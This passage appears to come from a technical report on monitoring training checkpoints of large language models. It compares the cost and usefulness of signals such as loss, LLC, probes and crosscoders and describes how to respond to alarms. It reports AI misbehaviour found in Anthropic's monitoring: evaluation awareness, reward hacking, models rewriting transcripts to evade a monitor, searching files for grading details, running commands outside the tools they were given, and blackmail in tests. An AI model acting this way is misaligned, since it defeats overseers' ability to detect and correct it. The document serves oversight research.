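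Nobody has shown that these settings suffice for a model of this size. Urdshals and colleagues had to shrink the sampling steps as their models grew. If smaller steps required chains ten times as long, 1,000 estimates would take 27 per cent of the run. Calibrating the settings at one checkpoint by trying five step sizes with each of four tether strengths takes another 20 estimates, or 8 billion tokens, and the developer may have to repeat the search as training proceeds.

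Most other signals take far less computation. The training program already computes the loss on each batch. A forward pass takes a third as much computation as training on the same text, so measuring the loss on 10 million tokens of fixed text at every checkpoint adds 0.02 per cent to the run's total. Measuring the weight norms at all 500,000 steps takes less computation than training on 200,000 tokens.

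The critical sharpness method of Kalra and colleagues takes about as much computation as two training steps when run on a full batch, so one measurement per checkpoint adds 0.4 per cent to the run's computation. Using a tenth of the batch would reduce this to 0.04 per cent but make the estimate noisier. Measuring on a full batch at every step would triple the computation.

The figures for probes and crosscoders depend on assumed sizes. With 100 properties, each with 10,000 labelled sentences of 30 tokens, probing every checkpoint adds about 0.07 per cent to the training run's computation, and fitting the classifiers adds very little more. With activations of 10,240 coordinates, a dictionary of 262,144 features and 800 million tokens of text, using a crosscoder to compare two checkpoints at the middle layer takes as much computation as training the model on about 350 million tokens, slightly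 less than one LLC estimate. Running the text through the two checkpoints accounts for three quarters of that. A single crosscoder for all 1,000 checkpoints would add about 1.2 per cent to the run's computation, but its dictionary would have 5.4 trillion weights, 54 times as many as the model.

Storage is a separate expense. The weights of one checkpoint take up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Restarting training exactly or measuring critical sharpness also requires the optimiser's running averages. The averages and a 32-bit copy of the weights take up about 1.2 terabytes per checkpoint, or 1.2 petabytes for all 1,000.

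### The signals side by side

The percentages below are the computation needed to monitor 1,000 checkpoints as a share of the training run's computation, except where the table gives another basis. The other columns are based on experiments in the earlier sections, most of which used much smaller models.

| Signal | Cost | Sensitivity | Interpretability | Main false alarm | Usable moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
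| Total loss | Already logged | Good for spikes, poor for narrow skills | Low | Change of data or learning rate | Every step |
| Loss on fixed tokens | 0.02% | Good for skills that the chosen text requires | Medium: a person can read the tokens that changed | Change of learning rate | Each checkpoint |
| Weight norms | Almost none | Good for optimiser faults, poor for new abilities | Low: shows only which layer changed size | Weight decay and learning rate | Every step |
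| Critical sharpness | 0.4% | Good for instability, unproven for new abilities | Low, except when it measures forgetting of a known dataset | Change of learning rate or batch size | Each checkpoint |
| LLC | 2.7%, plus calibration | Detected broad changes in small models | Low without separate estimates for parts of the network | Bad sampler settings or unstable training | On a schedule, or after an alarm |
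| Probes | 0.07% | Good for labelled properties, none for the rest | High | Drift, if the probe is fixed | Each checkpoint |
| Crosscoder | 0.002% per pair of checkpoints | Can reveal unlabelled features, but varies between runs | High, after reading and causal tests | Old features that look new | After an alarm |

The LLC and the crosscoder differ more in how much human work they require than in how much computation. A program can compare an LLC estimate, which is a single number, with a threshold, but somebody has to examine the long list of features that a crosscoder produces. This makes the crosscoder unsuitable as a routine alarm, even though fitting one for two checkpoints takes relatively little computation.

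### An order of use

The training program can log the loss, the gradient norm and the norm of each layer at every step, along with the learning rate, the data mixture and any change the engineers make. Engineers can use these logs to detect numerical faults and to explain many of the alarms from other signals.

At each checkpoint, the developer can measure the loss on fixed text, critical sharpness and a set of probes. The same forward passes also give prediction entropy and the effective dimension of the activations, two measures that did well in the comparison of 53. Probes for dangerous knowledge or unwanted traits deserve the most attention, because a person can immediately understand what their alarms mean.

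The LLC can be estimated at every tenth checkpoint, which takes 0.27 per cent of the run and gives a new value about every six hours. An alarm from another signal can trigger extra estimates on the checkpoints around it. If a check finds no ordinary cause for the alarm, a crosscoder or difference dictionary can compare the checkpoints before and after the change. With 20 such comparisons, all the monitoring takes about 0.8 per cent of the run, not counting calibration, evaluations or staff.

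Evenly spaced checkpoints are a poor choice at the start of training, because induction heads would probably form before the first one at step 500. Additional checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in Pythia, would cover this period and take little extra storage.

Reinforcement learning needs some signals of its own. Barez and colleagues review a study that used the uncertainty of the reward model, the drift of the policy and the diversity of its outputs to predict later reward hacking. Its predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82. If one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not were picked at random, the first would have the higher risk score about 82 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which checkpoints to examine, but not to justify stopping a run automatically.

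### What this order would miss

The crosscoder runs only when a routine signal sets off an alarm, so it can't catch every change those signals miss. Suppose a model learns to hide instructions in ordinary-looking text. If this skill affects few tokens, has no probe and barely changes the loss or curvature, no alarm goes off and nobody fits the crosscoder that might have revealed it. A scheduled LLC estimate could miss it too.

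The monitors can also miss slow changes, such as a disposition that strengthens slightly at every checkpoint. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed early one as well as with its predecessor would help, since small changes in the same direction add up, but only for properties that the developer measures. A change that begins and reverses within 500 steps may also not show up in the saved checkpoints, and a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger won't appear if the monitoring text lacks the trigger.

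Running some crosscoders on a fixed or random schedule would reduce the dependence on other alarms. Fifty comparisons would add only 0.1 per cent to the computation, but people would have to review the results. If one comparison produces 3,000 features that look new, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each will need 100 hours. Reviewers can use AI-written labels to shorten the list, but they might discard an important feature.

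Transcripts create the same problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording. The researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole message before fitting the dictionary. If 100 features are active on each token or averaged message, this reduces the number of activations to examine in a 500-token message from 50,000 to 100.

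In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, another AI model, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77 per cent of the time. But the averaged features identified the right message among ten only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for features of single tokens. Averaging therefore suits a first look at many transcripts, but a brief event in a long message could disappear in the average.

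### Anthropic's monitoring of post-training

Anthropic has described some of its monitoring in system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The cases below come from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. Researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and checked that its reconstruction error and number of active features were stable on other checkpoints. They then ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown on several sets of prompts.

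The comparison pointed to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. On four sets of scenarios meant to tempt the model into misbehaving, a feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first, first, third and fifth among the features that had grown most. On one of these sets, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. Ordinary pretraining documents showed little change. The rankings also included many mundane features, such as one for colons in a data format, so the researchers still had to decide which changes mattered.

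Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. When the researchers suppressed the related directions in the model's activations, misaligned behaviour increased in some tests, mainly cooperation with misuse. Even in the worst case, the model was no more misaligned than two earlier Claude models. The suppression experiment makes the finding much more informative than a list of changed features. But comparing two checkpoints can't show when the change happened or whether it was abrupt. The model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested, so the result doesn't show that the features gave earlier warning than its behaviour did.

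The researchers also amplified the difference between checkpoints in the model's outputs. For each possible next token, they calculated

amplified logit = later logit + α × (later logit − earlier logit)

With α at 1, a token whose probability has risen from 1 to 3 per cent gets a probability of about 9 per cent, if the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The amplified model more often mentioned that it was being tested, and did so sooner. This method needs no dictionary or labels, so it could be a useful early step after an alarm. However, it reveals only changes that affect the outputs on the chosen prompts.

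Anthropic monitored features on a larger scale during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. An automated pipeline found features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress. At intervals during post-training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed harmless groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

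In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be graded. In another, a faulty training task required the model to delete files but gave it no tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. Rewarding this workaround might have taught the model to ignore restrictions more generally. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems the review found, but it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal.

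These cases show that features can help people find transcripts worth reading. They don't show how many bad transcripts the pipeline missed, and the threshold is set to flag about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts for each feature. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted over post-training, so a rise in activation can mean different things at different checkpoints. For example, strengthening a feature for unsafe code could make the model refuse to continue instead of behaving worse. An alarm on such a feature therefore needs a causal test on the current checkpoint.

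According to a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, a key component of Anthropic's reinforcement-learning monitoring detected about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe issues. When Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts to avoid detection and could read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, about 40 per cent of the tested hacks fell below that threshold. Training against a monitor could push a model towards the same kind of evasion, which is a good reason not to do it.

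Later cards still include this kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on training data and model internals. It also rates the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, which may make it harder to monitor. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes in the coding environments most prone to cheating, and the model almost never mentioned this awareness.

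Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. The problem that the Sonnet 4.5 comparison helped identify therefore remains, and it makes behavioural tests a weaker check on internal alarms.

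The same release also shows that more data can alter the apparent shape of a change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had described an earlier rise in its models' general capabilities as a one-time jump, but now finds that a lasting change of slope fits better. That series compares finished models, but the same could happen with checkpoints, because a developer who has just seen a signal rise can't yet tell a one-time jump from the start of a steeper trend.

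### Responding to an alarm

Barez and colleagues set out a general procedure for acting on such signals during training. The developer monitors a quantity at each checkpoint, sets its acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, intervenes if a breach occurs, and then tests the model again. Setting the limits in advance matters because a team with a deadline can easily find an innocent explanation for a surprising number. For the hypothetical run, the limits might look like this:

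| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One signal crosses its threshold | Keep all nearby checkpoints and look for causes in the data, learning rate and numerical logs |
| The change persists without an ordinary cause, or a different kind of signal agrees | Save checkpoints more often, run extra evaluations and compare features |
| Evaluations find a dangerous ability or tendency above a fixed limit | Pause training, restrict access to the model and consider a rollback |

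Extra evaluations should target what the signal points to, which is much easier to identify when the alarm comes from a probe than from the LLC. Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning made abilities appear in less capable models than usual. The researchers could predict from small models alone whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Another study estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to trigger a harmful behaviour, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. Both methods could help an investigator judge a danger that is still rare or not yet visible.

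To follow a change that is still under way, the developer can save a checkpoint every 50 steps for the next 1,000 steps, which would take up 24 terabytes. To find when a past change happened, the developer can restart a copy of the run from the previous checkpoint and save more often. Replaying 500 steps takes 0.1 per cent of the run's computation. The replay may not match the original exactly, as K2-Horizon's repeated attempts to pass a loss spike showed.

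A rollback discards more work. Returning to a checkpoint 5,000 steps earlier means repeating 1 per cent of the run. If nothing else changes, the model may well learn the same thing again, so the developer also has to change the data, the training objective or the architecture. There is some evidence that changing the data can work, from a study that Barez and colleagues review. Researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. They filtered the data from the start, so the result doesn't show that filtering after a rollback would work equally well.

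Filtering is only possible if developers know which data led to the ability. It can also have side effects. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise the information that remained. Developers therefore have to re-test the model's other behaviour as well as the ability that caused the alarm. They also have to keep testing after training resumes, in case the ability returns.

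The tests must also be independent of the fix. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes keeping three sets of data separate. Its main monitors and audits are the final test, and nobody trains against them or tunes a fix to pass them. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to develop the fix. The training examples for the fix come from a third source. Improvement on the final test is then better evidence of a real change, but the process can be slow. Anthropic took several months to develop a fix for Claude models resorting to blackmail in test scenarios.

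Barez and colleagues conclude that no published system runs the whole loop at scale. Their closest example is the persona-vector work, which covers each step but only for fine-tuning. Developers would therefore have to test the procedure, including the decision to stop and the restart, on smaller runs before relying on it in a frontier run.

### Weighing a pause against a weak signal

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run costs $12.5 million in computation. A one-day pause costs $480,000, or 3.8 per cent of the total, if all 10,000 chips stand idle. That is more than estimating the LLC at all 1,000 checkpoints, which costs 2.7 per cent. The pause would cost less if the chips could do other work, and more if the delay affected a product launch.

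Suppose 5 per cent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example with five signals, and one real transition in ten is dangerous. Pausing for a day at every alarm would then take 200 pauses, on average, to catch one dangerous transition and cost $96 million, almost eight times as much as the run. If two signals had to agree, 56 per cent of alarms would be real, and catching a dangerous transition would take about 18 pauses and cost $8.6 million. One LLC estimate and one crosscoder comparison cost about $600 in computation, and training can continue while they run.

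These figures favour investigating a weak signal before stopping the run, though a large enough harm could justify stopping immediately, despite the greater expense. The risk added by the delay depends on the stage of training. During pretraining, the model only predicts text, and the developer can return to a saved checkpoint if the investigation confirms the danger. Another day of training therefore adds little risk if nobody uses the new checkpoints and the weights are secure.

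During reinforcement learning, the model may run commands and use tools. In one of the flagged transcripts, Anthropic found Mythos Preview using an application finder to run commands outside the tools it had been given. A pause is easier to justify on weaker evidence during this kind of training, and suspending one type of task instead of the whole run may be enough.

Restricting access to a checkpoint is less disruptive than stopping the run and may prevent more harm. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when it first deployed the model internally. The most concerning behaviour in the early pilot appeared during complex internal work rather than in the evaluations. Monitoring had shown loosely similar reward hacking during training, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. A developer could therefore decide in advance that an unexplained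 alarm blocks internal deployment of that checkpoint and its successors until the extra evaluations are complete, even if training continues.
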